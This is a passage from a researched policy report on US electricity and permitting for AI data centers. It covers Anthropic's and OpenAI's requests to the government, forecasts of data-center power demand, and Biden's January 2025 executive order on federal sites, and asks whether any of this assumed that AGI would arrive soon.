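Anthropic had planned to use 2 GW for a single training run in 2027, an estimate that now looks high. Even in 2028, the whole New Carlisle campus should have less power than that for computing.

Anthropic worked backward from 2028 to find out when the government would have to act. A frontier data center would take 18 to 24 months to build, so developers needed most of their permits by 2026. Connecting new power plants to the grid typically took four to six years, which Anthropic wanted to cut to two or three. It suggested that the government choose sites by December 2025 and finish environmental reviews by June 2026.

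Several proposals bypassed state and local governments. Developers could lease Defense or Energy Department land, which would free them from local zoning rules. The Energy Department could also use a 2005 law to become a partner in new transmission lines and approve them in place of state regulators. Anthropic suggested that, as a last resort, the president could use the Defense Production Act to make utilities connect frontier training sites, or the Energy Secretary could do so with a 202(c) emergency order, which the Secretary would have to renew every 90 days.

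Anthropic wanted developers to be free to choose any source of power. It thought solar, batteries and geothermal might be the most economical for the next few years, and called new nuclear plants impractical for meeting its 2028 deadline. Someone planning around an AGI forecast would make the same choice, but so would someone planning for a fast race with China. Anthropic based the deadline on its projections for training runs, and argued for its plan on grounds of national security and economic leadership, without giving a date for powerful AI.

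### OpenAI's request for 100 GW a year

In its later requests, OpenAI based its case more on China's growing electricity supply and the number of people using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (September 2025) stated that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users and that the number of messages was doubling every eight months. It asked again for priority under the Defense Production Act, and for federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips.

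On October 27, Lehane (2025) asked the White House to set a national target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year, roughly double the 51 GW that the country added in 2024. This request was much broader than the 100 GW in OpenAI's 2024 comments, which was what AI alone might need by 2030. The new target would also cover ordinary growth in demand and replace retiring power plants.

Lehane argued that an "electron gap" with China threatened the American lead in AI, since China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024. That comparison overstates the difference in usable electricity. Anthropic took a similar figure from an analysis of China's record year for solar and wind, and solar and wind farms produce far less on average than their rated capacity.

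AGI appeared in the October letter only in a statement of OpenAI's mission. Lehane asked for tax credits, a national reserve of materials such as copper and aluminum, faster permits, and quicker grid connections for large customers that can cut their power use when the grid is strained. One of the tax credits covered 35% of the cost of chip factories, and OpenAI wanted to extend it to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

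In 2026 companies also began promising to pay for the power they used. In January, Microsoft pledged to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of its infrastructure and to refuse local tax breaks, according to tED magazine's *Microsoft Launches “Community First” AI Infrastructure Plan*. Google committed in *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* to paying for all the power its data centers used and any new infrastructure their growth required. Google was still asking for federal help with permits. It also called for an "Eisenhower Highway Program" for the grid, according to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*.

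These promises cost the companies less than they might seem to, because electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data center.

### Which requests the government adopted

The government did much of what the companies asked, but it had already started on several of the measures before they asked.

| Request | Who asked, and when | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land for data centers | Anthropic, March 2025 | **Already policy.** Biden ordered agencies to find sites in January 2025, and the Energy Department chose four in July |
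| Federal investment funds and purchase guarantees | OpenAI, March 2025 | **Already proposed** by the Trump administration, according to Lehane |
| Faster nuclear licensing | Anthropic, July 2025 | **Already policy.** Trump ordered it in May 2025 |
| Faster environmental reviews | Anthropic and OpenAI, March 2025 | **Partly existing policy.** Trump had begun to simplify reviews in general, and ordered faster permits for data centers in July |
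| Faster grid connections for data centers that can cut their power use | Anthropic, July 2025; OpenAI, September 2025 | **Followed later.** The Energy Secretary directed FERC in October 2025 to start work on a rule for large loads |
| 50 GW of new power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic, March 2025 | **Not adopted** as a federal target |
| 100 GW of new capacity a year | OpenAI, October 2025 | **Not adopted** as a federal target |
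| Chip tax credit for data centers | OpenAI, October 2025 | **Not in a federal order.** It would need an act of Congress |

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's March response. The plan came out four months after that response, so officials may well have used Anthropic's ideas, but the similarity does not prove that they did.

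Officials and companies could have reached the same proposals separately. The White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) shows that the government was already studying the problem before the March submissions. Both groups also had access to the same outside research, including the work by RAND and the Institute for Progress that Anthropic cites in its July report.

Sometimes the government approached the companies first. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote to the Energy Department about building on federal land because the department had asked developers for their views. Park (2025), writing for OpenAI, listed what a site would need, including at least 300 buildable acres. But he would not commit the company to using federal land, and said it would first have to decide whether doing so would speed up construction.

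Stronger evidence of influence would be an unusual proposal that one company made first and the government adopted nearly unchanged. The most distinctive proposals were the power targets, and the government adopted neither. Its goal of 300 GW of new nuclear power was for 2050, more than 20 years after Anthropic's deadlines. Companies may still have influenced policy in private meetings. OpenAI's 5 GW pitch, for example, reached the White House less than four months before Biden's order on federal sites.

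### Commercial interest and company spending

AI companies benefit from urgency whether or not they expect AGI soon. A 35% tax credit would be worth $35 billion if it applied to the entire cost of OpenAI's proposed $100 billion campus. Park also asked for low-interest loans and purchase guarantees. Such measures would reduce the risk to private investors, as Park wrote, by passing some of it to taxpayers.

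In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger thezvi wrote that an unkind reader would call much of OpenAI's March submission "corporate jingoistic propaganda." A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee in November 2025 cited analysts' concern that OpenAI had become "too big to fail" and questioned Altman's statement that the company was not looking for a bailout.

The companies were risking a great deal of money themselves. OpenAI and its partners promised to have $500 billion and 10 GW of data centers committed by the end of 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). Anthropic announced it would spend $50 billion on American data centers, according to MediaPost's *Tech Companies Pledge Billions For U.S. Data Centers*. If demand for AI falls short, the companies and their investors could lose much of this money.

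The spending is good evidence that the companies expected to sell a lot of AI, but much weaker evidence that they expected AGI by a particular year. In its 2024 pitch, OpenAI projected $40 billion a year in revenue from a single campus and did not mention AGI. Announced totals also include partners' money and plans that companies can later cut back. If the government guaranteed a company's loans or purchases, the company's willingness to build would be weaker evidence of its confidence.

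Anthropic's March 2025 letter also asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful AI for national-security risks. If the evidence showed critical risks, Anthropic wrote, the law should require developers, including itself, to carry out tests. This request is a better sign of what Anthropic believed, because testing rules would add to its costs without getting it cheaper or faster power, though they might favor large companies over smaller rivals.

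## Forecasts of data-center electricity demand

Federal officials had the government's own estimates of how much power data centers would need, so they did not have to rely on the AI companies'. In December 2024 the Energy Department's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers would use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. In June 2026 the lab's central estimate for 2030 was 11.8%. Between the two studies, the department warned that the risk of power outages could rise a hundredfold by 2030. All these forecasts extrapolate from chip sales, construction plans or customers' requests for power, and none assumes AGI.

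### Counting servers and adding up requests

A bottom-up forecast starts with the equipment. Analysts estimate how many servers are running and multiply by the average power each one draws, the hours in a year, and an overhead factor for cooling and power losses:

annual electricity = servers × average power × 8,760 hours × overhead

A data center with 1 GW of equipment would use about 8.4 TWh a year, or roughly 0.2% of US electricity consumption. This assumes that the equipment draws 80% of its maximum power on average and that cooling and losses add 20% (1 GW × 0.8 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours).

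Analysts estimate the number of servers by taking last year's total, adding new shipments and subtracting machines that have reached the end of their working lives. This method works best over short periods. Forecasts three or four years ahead can draw on chip orders and buildings under construction, but Smith (2025), one of the Berkeley Lab researchers, called longer ones "much more speculative" in a talk titled *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. It is also hard to tell from chip orders where the demand will be.

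Utilities need to know where demand will be, so they start with the connections that customers have requested. They discount the total for projects that will not go ahead and include the rest in the forecasts they file with FERC. In *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, a report for the consulting firm Grid Strategies, Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) added up these filings. In 2022 utilities and grid operators expected peak demand to grow by 24 GW over five years. They raised that to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. Data centers accounted for about 90 GW of the 2025 figure.

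### The Berkeley Lab studies

In 2025 officials had a bottom-up study from December 2024. It estimated that data centers used 58 TWh in 2014 and 176 TWh in 2023, and would use 325 to 580 TWh by 2028 (Berkeley Lab 2025). At the high end, consumption would more than triple in five years.

The forecast was compatible with different energy policies. Biden's Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, said in the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, "We can meet this growth with clean energy." Seven months later, Trump's Energy Department cited the same study in a report on the dangers of closing coal and gas plants.

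The laboratory's next study, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, June 2026), estimated that data centers would use 649 TWh in 2030, compared with 192 TWh in 2024. The range for 2030 was 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity use. For 2028, the study expected 464 TWh, close to the middle of the previous study's range for that year.

The outlook for 2028 changed little because several large revisions partly offset one another:

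- **Fewer but more powerful chips.** Market researchers cut their forecasts of AI-chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, but raised their forecasts of revenue. Buyers were moving to more expensive chips that each use more power.
- **Custom chips.** The 2024 study counted only GPUs. The new one also included the AI chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves, which made up 27% of AI-chip shipments in 2024.
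- **Less busy servers.** The 2024 study assumed that AI servers doing inference ran at 40% of their computing capacity on average. Industry experts told the researchers that this was much too high, because companies install enough servers for the busiest times of day. The new study assumed that utilization would reach only 20% by 2030.

Inference is the largest source of uncertainty in the new study. For example, if a server rated at 10 kW runs at full power 20% of the time and draws 2 kW when idle, it averages 3.6 kW. If it runs at full power 30% of the time and draws 3 kW when idle, it averages 5.1 kW. When Smith and colleagues tested a similar change for all inference servers, their 2030 estimate rose by 21% with the same number of chips.

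| Assumption | Data-center use in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 649 TWh | 11.8% |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh | 10.5% |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh | 12.1% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | 10.7% |
| Inference servers work more and idle at higher power | 782 TWh | 14.2% |
| All the low assumptions together | 521 TWh | 9.5% |
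| All the high assumptions together | 843 TWh | 15.3% |

The central estimate may be a little high, because it assigns all the world's custom AI chips to the United States, while Google, for example, runs some of its chips in Asia and Europe.

The percentages also depend on how much electricity other users consume. Smith and colleagues used a forecast in which other electricity use grows by 24% between 2024 and 2030, so data centers account for only a third of total growth. If other use stayed flat, data centers' 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total.

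A forecast in gigawatts can sound much larger than one in terawatt-hours. Data centers that use 649 TWh in a year draw 74 GW on average. But data centers use only about half the capacity of their grid connections on average, partly because they need backup equipment and time for maintenance. Smith and colleagues therefore calculated that the same data centers would need 148 GW of connections.

### The July 2025 grid report

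In one of the orders he signed in April 2025 to support coal, Trump directed the Energy Department to find regions at risk of power shortages. The results would guide federal interventions, including orders to keep plants open. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025) simulated the grids of 2024 and 2030, hour by hour, under the weather of 12 past years. The average number of hours with a shortage rose from 8.1 a year in 2024 to about 818 in 2030 if plants closed as their owners had announced, and to 270 even if none closed.

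In its announcement, the department warned that "blackouts could increase by 100 times" (U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Releases Report on Evaluating U.S. Grid Reliability and Security* (2025)). But according to the report itself, grid operators would not let demand grow enough to cause these shortages, and the shortfall represents "unrealizable AI and data center load growth." The model therefore mostly measured how much new demand the grid could not accept. New England and New York, where the department added no data centers in the model, stayed within its reliability limits even with the closures.

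The result depends on three main assumptions, and critics objected to all of them.

The department assumed that electricity demand would grow by 101 GW by 2030, with data centers accounting for 50 GW. Outside estimates of data-center growth ranged from about 35 to 108 GW, and the department chose a figure near their median. GridLab, a group that analyzes the power grid, called the total very aggressive but "not necessarily unreasonable," and objected that the department had ignored data centers' ability to use less power when the grid is strained.

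The department may also have counted some data-center demand twice, because it added its own estimate to a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. It acknowledged that it was difficult to tell how much data-center demand that forecast already included. Still, the 50 GW figure is close to Berkeley Lab's 2026 central estimate, which implies that data centers' average draw will grow by 52 GW between 2024 and 2030.

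The Department of Energy assumed that 104 GW of plants would retire by 2030, including 71 GW of coal and 25 GW of gas. Only about half of these closures were confirmed. St. John reports in *Critics fear Trump will use flawed DOE report to push pro-coal agenda* that owners had announced the rest but had not started the formal process, and that many were already delaying closures because demand was rising. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the department's own statistics agency, listed 52 GW of planned retirements. The department had anticipated this objection and noted that its total was close to the one in the EIA's long-term outlook.

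The department counted 209 GW of new capacity, mostly solar, with 32 GW of wind, 31 GW of batteries and 20 GW of gas. It included only projects at an advanced stage, such as those with signed connection agreements, so its count had very little capacity added after 2026. In their *Request for Rehearing of the Clean Energy Organizations* (2025), the American Clean Power Association, Advanced Energy United and ACORE pointed out that the EIA listed 262 GW of planned capacity, including almost 40 GW of gas and 66 GW of batteries. The department had also left out two nuclear plants that were preparing to reopen. These trade groups' members sell wind, solar and batteries, and would lose business if old plants stayed open. But GridLab found a similar gap in gas and batteries, even though the EIA data it used gave a slightly lower total than the department's.

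The department classed only 22 GW of the new supply as "firm," a label that excluded batteries, wind and solar. The label affected the report's message more than its calculations, since the model still included wind and solar output and discharged batteries during shortages. Leaving out later projects mattered more than the label. If no plants closed, the modeled grid needed only 23 GW of perfectly reliable capacity to bring the risk back to an acceptable level. The EIA's list had about 20 GW more gas and 35 GW more batteries than the department counted. No real plant is perfectly reliable, and some of these projects would be in the wrong places, but they could provide much of the capacity needed.

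A department spokesperson told St. John that the report was meant to show what would happen if only the most certain projects were finished. Leaving out uncertain new plants is a reasonable way to test a grid, but the department also included uncertain retirements, and both choices made shortages look more likely.

Attorneys general from nine states argued that the Department of Energy had assumed markets, grid operators and regulators would do nothing for five years, Canary Media reported. Kent Chandler, a former chairman of Kentucky's utility commission, called the assumptions "near-extreme" in the free-market R Street Institute's *Clean energy groups challenge DOE grid reliability report*.

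The department justified its report by citing the need to win "the AI arms race," and its preference for firm power fits the goal of energy dominance. The report used 2030 only as the end of the planning period it studied.

### Why the forecasts may be too high

If a forecast of electricity demand is too high, customers may pay for power plants that nobody needs, and if it is too low, the risk of blackouts rises, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

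Duplicate requests are the most obvious source of overestimates. A developer planning one data center can ask several utilities for power and build wherever it gets the best offer. An extra request costs little, and many of the requests behind utilities' forecasts come from developers who have not signed a contract, according to London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025). Many utilities also have little reason to doubt these requests, because regulators let them earn a return on what they build.

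In a study for an environmental group, London Economics added up the electricity demand that US grid operators and utilities expected from data centers, estimated how many AI chips that demand implied, and compared the result with expected world production. The planned data centers would need 90% of the growth in global chip supply through 2030, but the United States accounts for less than half of global chip demand. If the country got half of the new chips, developers could equip only a little over half of the planned capacity.

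Wilson and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy. A forecast based on chip shipments implied about 65 GW of data-center growth by 2030, and a database of individual projects showed about 60 GW due to open before 2029. They concluded that the utilities' 90 GW was probably about 25 GW too high. However, the chip-based forecast dated from mid-2024, so it was older than the utility forecasts it was used to check.

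They also found a sign of error in the utilities' forecasts. Together, the forecasts implied that new demand would average 96% of its peak, whereas the large data centers served by the utility Dominion in Virginia averaged 82% of theirs in 2024.

Some forecasters have already lowered their estimates. In January 2026 PJM cut its forecast of peak demand in summer 2027 from about 164 GW to 160 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026). Even a genuine request may produce demand later than planned, because power shortages can delay construction. The World Resources Institute cites an analysis in which such shortages added two to six years.

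Duplicate requests do not affect bottom-up forecasts in the same way, because a company can install each chip in only one place. Those forecasts depend on estimates of chip sales, which market researchers often revise.

### Why the forecasts may be too low

Several forecasters have raised their estimates substantially. In early 2025 the International Energy Agency expected US data centers to use about 430 TWh in 2030. Berkeley Lab's 2026 estimate, made with a broadly similar method, is 50% higher. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, a range 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios. EPRI includes announced projects as well as those under construction, so some of the increase may come from plans that developers will drop.

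Bank of America's analysts expect data-center demand to exceed utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 GW through 2030 (Wilden 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*). That gap alone exceeds the 90 GW of data-center growth that Wilson and colleagues considered too high. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, has modeled a less extreme case, in which data-center demand grows 30% faster through 2030 than the firm previously assumed.

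Servers could also use more power than Berkeley Lab expects. Some industry experts told its researchers that an AI server kept ready to answer users quickly might draw 50% of its rated power when idle. The highest figure the researchers tested was 30%.

### Forecasts compared with actual use

Past trends in data-center demand have been a poor guide to the future. Slides published by the Environmental Law Institute review the laboratory's earlier studies. One early study raised the possibility that demand would double again by 2011. Demand was instead nearly flat from 2008 to 2014, as companies moved to large, efficient data centers and used each server more fully. The 2016 study raised the possibility that demand would stay flat until 2020. Demand roughly tripled between 2014 and 2023, and servers with several GPUs drove much of the increase.

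When the Trump administration took office, the increase was not yet obvious in national figures. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) found that total US electricity demand had not grown rapidly in recent years, although demand in some regions had, and utilities expected much more growth.

Smith and colleagues estimate that data-center electricity use has since grown faster each year, by 14% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, reaching about 234 TWh in 2025 and 302 TWh in 2026. The 2024 total was at the low end of the laboratory's projected range. The later figures are partly projections, and all of the figures come from a model of installed equipment, not from electricity meters.

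The EIA's figures show a similar acceleration, but they combine data centers with other commercial customers such as shops and offices. Commercial electricity use grew 2.9% in 2025, and the EIA expects it to grow 3.7% in 2026, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). The EIA expects total US consumption to grow 2.2% in 2026. If both the EIA and Berkeley Lab are right, data centers will account for about three-quarters of that increase.

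Utilities' forecasts look much harder to meet. The filings that Wilson and colleagues added up imply that total electricity use will grow by an average of 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030, but the EIA expects growth of only 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027. To reach the utilities' total, consumption would then have to grow by more than 8% a year from 2028 through 2030, about as fast as in the 1950s.

### Whether any forecast assumes AGI

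Smith and colleagues exclude "technological breakthroughs" from their scenarios because estimating their effects would require speculation. The market researchers who supply their chip data look at manufacturers' production plans, orders and sales. EPRI counts existing, unfinished and announced data centers, and utilities count requests. The Energy Department chose its 50 GW figure from forecasts of this kind.

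Beliefs about AGI can still affect these forecasts indirectly, because a company that expects AGI soon may order more chips and request more power. The totals do not show how much demand comes from such beliefs.

Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab assume that training took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will take only about 20% in 2030. In their central estimate, all training in the United States will use about 71 TWh in 2030, an average of 8 GW before cooling. Anthropic's plan called for 20 to 25 GW for frontier training alone by 2028. The split between training and inference is uncertain, but most of the growth in Berkeley Lab's forecast comes from inference, or running AI models for users, and does not depend on anyone building AGI.

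## The January 2025 order on data centers at federal sites

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to lease land to private companies, which would build data centers for training frontier AI models and have the centers running by the end of 2027. The companies would pay for everything, including enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour. The order did not mention AGI. The officials behind it attributed the urgency to the growing size of training runs and competition with other countries. They also attached conditions on climate, labor and market competition that someone working to an AGI deadline would probably have left out.

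### The procedure

The text in the Federal Register sets out the steps:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | The Defense and Energy Departments each name at least three sites |
| March 15, 2025 | The Interior Department names land for clean power plants and at least five priority zones for geothermal energy |
| March 31, 2025 | Defense and Energy open competitions for developers, which close within 30 days |
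| Close of the competitions | Defense finishes a general environmental review of AI data centers |
| June 30, 2025 | Defense and Energy announce the winners and the terms for leases |
| September 30, 2025 | Energy starts using its powers to get transmission lines built near the sites |
| End of 2025 | Agencies issue all the permits needed for construction |
| January 1, 2026 | Developers start building |
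| December 31, 2027 | The data centers and their power supply run at full capacity |

The departments were to favor sites near high-voltage lines, close to communities that wanted a data center, and away from wetlands and other waters that would require extra permits. The Interior Department was to look for land near lines with at least 1 GW of spare capacity (the order's only figure in gigawatts), or where upgrades could create that capacity.

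Ben Della Rocca, the National Security Council official who led the drafting, called the use of federal land the order's centerpiece in ChinaTalk's interview *How to Build Compute in America*. A developer on Defense or Energy Department land can bypass many state and local land-use permits. But leasing the land is a federal decision, so it requires a NEPA review.

The schedule left six months between choosing the winners and issuing their permits. On the day of the order, the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) put the average time for a full environmental impact statement at about four years. A federal wetlands permit could take up to two years. To save time, the Defense Department would study the general effects of AI data centers before anyone had won a site, so that later reviews could build on that work. Agencies would also look for categorical exclusions. New transmission lines would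 take too long for the 2027 target, which helps explain the preference for sites near existing lines.

The order's deadlines were flexible. Each department had to name three sites only "if possible," agencies could issue permits after 2025 if the law required more time, and the dates for construction and operation were targets. Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before either department had chosen a developer, but his administration kept the plan to lease federal land.

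### Which data centers qualified

Only frontier AI data centers were eligible for the sites. A company had to be able to use the data center to develop a state-of-the-art model "within a reasonable time frame," and a model could count as state of the art for either its performance or the amount of computation used to develop it.

The definition required a facility to be capable of developing models, so one that could only run finished models would not have qualified, however large it was. Applicants also had to describe the frontier training they planned to do, and the departments had to consider the quality of those plans when choosing winners. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* likewise describes the order's main subject as large data centers capable of developing state-of-the-art models.

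The definition was still broad. It set no minimum size, and a data center that could train a frontier model might be used mostly to answer users' questions. The performance standard could even have covered fairly small sites, since some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with training runs that a 40 MW cluster could handle. Officials had much larger data centers in mind, which the White House described as "gigawatt-scale" in its fact sheet on the order.

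### What developers had to accept

Developers would pay for the data centers, the power plants and any transmission upgrades. They would also pay for the agencies' environmental reviews, the land at market price, and the eventual removal of the buildings.

The power had to come from new clean sources that could deliver it to the data center. Renewables, nuclear power, and fossil-fuel plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide counted as clean. As Axios pointed out in *Biden AI plan leaves unresolved questions about natural gas' role* (2025), this excluded ordinary gas plants. A developer also could not meet the requirement by buying power from an existing reactor, because the source had to be new.

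Matching power supply to use in every hour is much harder than matching the totals over a year. A 1 GW data center that runs around the clock uses 24 GWh a day. A developer using solar panels that average a quarter of their rated output would need 4 GW of them to produce that much, plus batteries for the night and a reserve for cloudy weeks. Under a yearly rule, the developer could have bought the same amount of solar power and drawn on the grid after dark.

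Several conditions concerned the AI models themselves. Developers had to follow federal standards for physical security, cybersecurity and supply chains. These covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Developers also had to:

- sign an agreement with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to help evaluate models developed or run at the site for national-security and other serious risks
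- report who was investing in the project, and limit the role of any investor the government considered a security risk
- give the government access to the models for national-security work, on terms at least as good as the market offered

Another condition required developers to buy an "appropriate share" of advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to use them as soon as practicable. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that officials would work out the amount for each project.

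The order reserved at least one award for a consortium of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified one applied. Developers also had to plan to offer startups and small firms any computing power they were not using for frontier training or other commitments.

The labor standards had less legal force than the administration suggested. The White House fact sheet listed prevailing wages and good labor relations among the obligations in the leases, but the order lists wages, apprenticeships and union agreements for construction among 16 factors for choosing developers. A developer with a weak labor plan could in principle have won because of its financing or security.

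### How the order was written

The first public step toward the order was the White House meeting on September 12, 2024, that led to OpenAI's pitch for 5 GW campuses. The White House's guest list (2024) included Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and the heads of two power companies, AES and Exelon. The officials there included the national security adviser, the energy secretary, two senior climate advisers, Della Rocca, and Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI. After leaving office, Buchanan said he expected systems close to AGI within a few years.

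The administration launched a task force on data centers at the meeting, under the National Economic Council, the National Security Council and the deputy chief of staff's office. The largest technology companies repeated their promises to reach net-zero carbon emissions, so a preference for clean power did not conflict with their public statements.

In a letter to Biden published by the National Consumer Law Center (2024) on October 4, public-interest organizations raised concerns about how the meeting with technology and energy executives was run. The task force's October 29 meeting on software for connecting clean power to the grid included nonprofit groups as well as power companies and grid operators, according to the White House (2024).

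Others were already proposing federal land for AI before Biden signed the order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024) was published four weeks earlier.

Della Rocca's explanation of the order starts with the same growth in training computation that the Institute for Progress used. He told ChinaTalk that training would need gigawatts of power within a few years, even with more efficient chips. Serving users around the country was a separate need, which would take many smaller data centers. The order was mainly meant to meet the need for training, on the schedule he expected leading developers to require. He said all of this assumed that companies would keep training models in the same way, a condition that many forecasts leave out.

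On the day of the signing, Tarun Chhabra, the White House's coordinator for technology and national security, told reporters that he expected leading developers to want training data centers of up to 5 GW by around 2028 (Parvini 2025, *Biden signs executive order that seeks to grow artificial intelligence infrastructure*). The campuses in OpenAI's pitch were the same size, though an official could have reached a similar figure independently by extrapolating the growth of training. The companies' private forecasts did reach the White House, whose *AI Assessment* noted that leading developers' internal forecasts of power use were even higher than the published ones. Like Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2028, Chhabra's figure now looks too high.

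Della Rocca joined Anthropic in 2025, according to TribLive's *How much energy does AI really need?*, so he has since had a professional interest in faster construction. Anthropic's July 2025 plan included two ideas he had worked on in government: leasing Defense and Energy Department land, and making the Energy Department a partner in transmission lines. But his account agrees with what Chhabra told reporters before either man could know how the order would turn out.

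### Whether the conditions would slow construction

The technology industry liked the offer of land but disliked the terms. In *Good Intentions, Bad Execution*, Patrick Hedger, policy director of the trade group NetChoice, welcomed the faster permits but predicted that rules on labor, materials and energy would delay projects and discourage investment. He compared the order with Biden's slow programs for electric-car chargers and broadband. He did not estimate how long the delays would be.

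In the same ChinaTalk interview, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress objected that the clean-power rule in practice ruled out gas, because carbon capture would not be ready in time. He also thought NEPA could cancel out much of the time saved by avoiding state and local permits. But he supported tying federal help to security, as his own plan did.

Della Rocca answered some of these points in the interview. He said that developers could build solar plants quickly, and that the government had already studied the environmental effects of solar power on some western federal land. He thought conventional geothermal plants could contribute meaningfully by 2028, with newer designs later, but he did not expect nuclear power to help until the 2030s. If the government could approve clean projects faster than other plants, he said, companies would have a strong reason to choose them, because putting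 a model into use six to twelve months earlier could be worth a lot of money.

This is a good argument for approving clean power quickly, but a weaker one for requiring it. If solar or geothermal power is the fastest choice at a site, a developer will choose it without a requirement. The rule makes a difference only where something else would be cheaper or faster, such as a gas plant or spare power from the existing grid. The shortage of gas turbines does make the rule less of a burden, because a developer who had not already ordered turbines had little chance of running a new gas plant by 2027.

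Della Rocca warned that legal shortcuts in environmental review could backfire. If an agency has not met its obligations, opponents can sue, and a court can stop the project before construction begins. He therefore thought careful compliance could save time.

Environmental and consumer advocates had the opposite complaint. Ben Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana objected that data centers were getting special access to land and exemptions from environmental law while households faced higher bills, Utility Dive reported. Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* criticized the permit deadline because it put winning the AI race ahead of careful review. It also suggested that the long list of requirements might favor large companies, which could afford to comply, over the small ones the order was supposed to help.

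The order gave the Energy Department 60 days to propose reporting requirements that included data centers' water use, but set no deadline for making them final. Another complaint Parvini reported, that the order did not tell agencies to collect information on water use, was therefore only partly right.

### AGI, competition and the order's other aims

The order does not mention AGI or an equivalent. The closest phrase is "powerful future systems," which, under the order, the United States should keep out of its adversaries' hands. The phrase could include AGI, but it could also mean a model that is only better at hacking. The dangers Chhabra described to reporters were cyberattacks and help with building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and he said current systems already posed significant risks of this kind.

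The White House's economic estimates also suggest that it did not expect AGI soon. Its *AI Assessment* cited forecasts that AI would raise productivity by 0.07% to 1.5% a year over the next decade. An economist who expected machines to do almost any cognitive task by 2028 would probably forecast much larger gains.

The target date fits an AGI timeline better, since a data center that opened at the end of 2027 would be useful to someone who expected AGI in 2028. The usual political explanation for a near deadline cannot apply, because Biden would have been out of office for almost three years by then. But the order's stated reason for the timing is to keep the United States ahead of competitors who are already "racing to take the lead." That reason and Chhabra's forecast for 2028 are together enough to explain the date.

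The order also called for a list of up to ten federal sites where new nuclear plants could supply AI data centers by the end of 2035, much later than its other deadlines. Those plants would come too late for anyone planning around AGI in 2028, and this part of the order fits better with the administration's existing support for nuclear power.

The limits on who could apply for the sites are the strongest evidence that the drafters were concerned with frontier AI in particular. A steel company could not have applied, and neither could an ordinary cloud-computing company with no way to train a leading model. Some of the order's nationwide measures covered data centers in general, such as a search for existing federal permits that could speed up their construction.

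The conditions show that the administration accepted some risk to AI development for the sake of other goals. Developers had to have their clean power in place when a data center began operating, so a shortage of clean power could have kept a finished training site idle. An official who believed that AGI was about three years away, and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage, would have had trouble accepting that risk. Such an official would probably also have preferred to give the most computing power to the strongest developer, but the order directed the departments to consider how each award would affect competition and whether the applicant already had a federal site.

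These conditions followed from existing administration policy. Biden wanted a pollution-free power sector by 2035, and the *AI Assessment* gave that goal as the reason AI would need clean energy. Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) counted a dozen mentions of "clean power" in the order.

Some of the drafters may still have expected AGI soon. They could have accepted the climate and labor rules to get agreement within the administration, or believed that clean power would be ready in time. Someone who expected AI to become far more dangerous within a few years would also have had particular reason to want the security rules and model evaluations. In the ChinaTalk interview, the host suggested that AGI was coming too soon for new geothermal plants to help. Della Rocca replied by describing what different kinds of plant could supply before and after 2028, but did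 not say when he expected AGI.

Other officials cited competition. Navtej Dhillon, deputy director of the National Economic Council, warned against letting critical technologies go overseas and named China as a potential competitor, according to SpaceDaily. Biden's former deputy energy secretary, David Turk, told a House committee three months later that the country was in "a global AI race" (Turk 2025, *Testimony of David M. Turk*). Concern about competition and the forecasts for training explain the order's urgency and its focus on frontier models, without any assumption about when AGI would arrive.

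## The Stargate announcement

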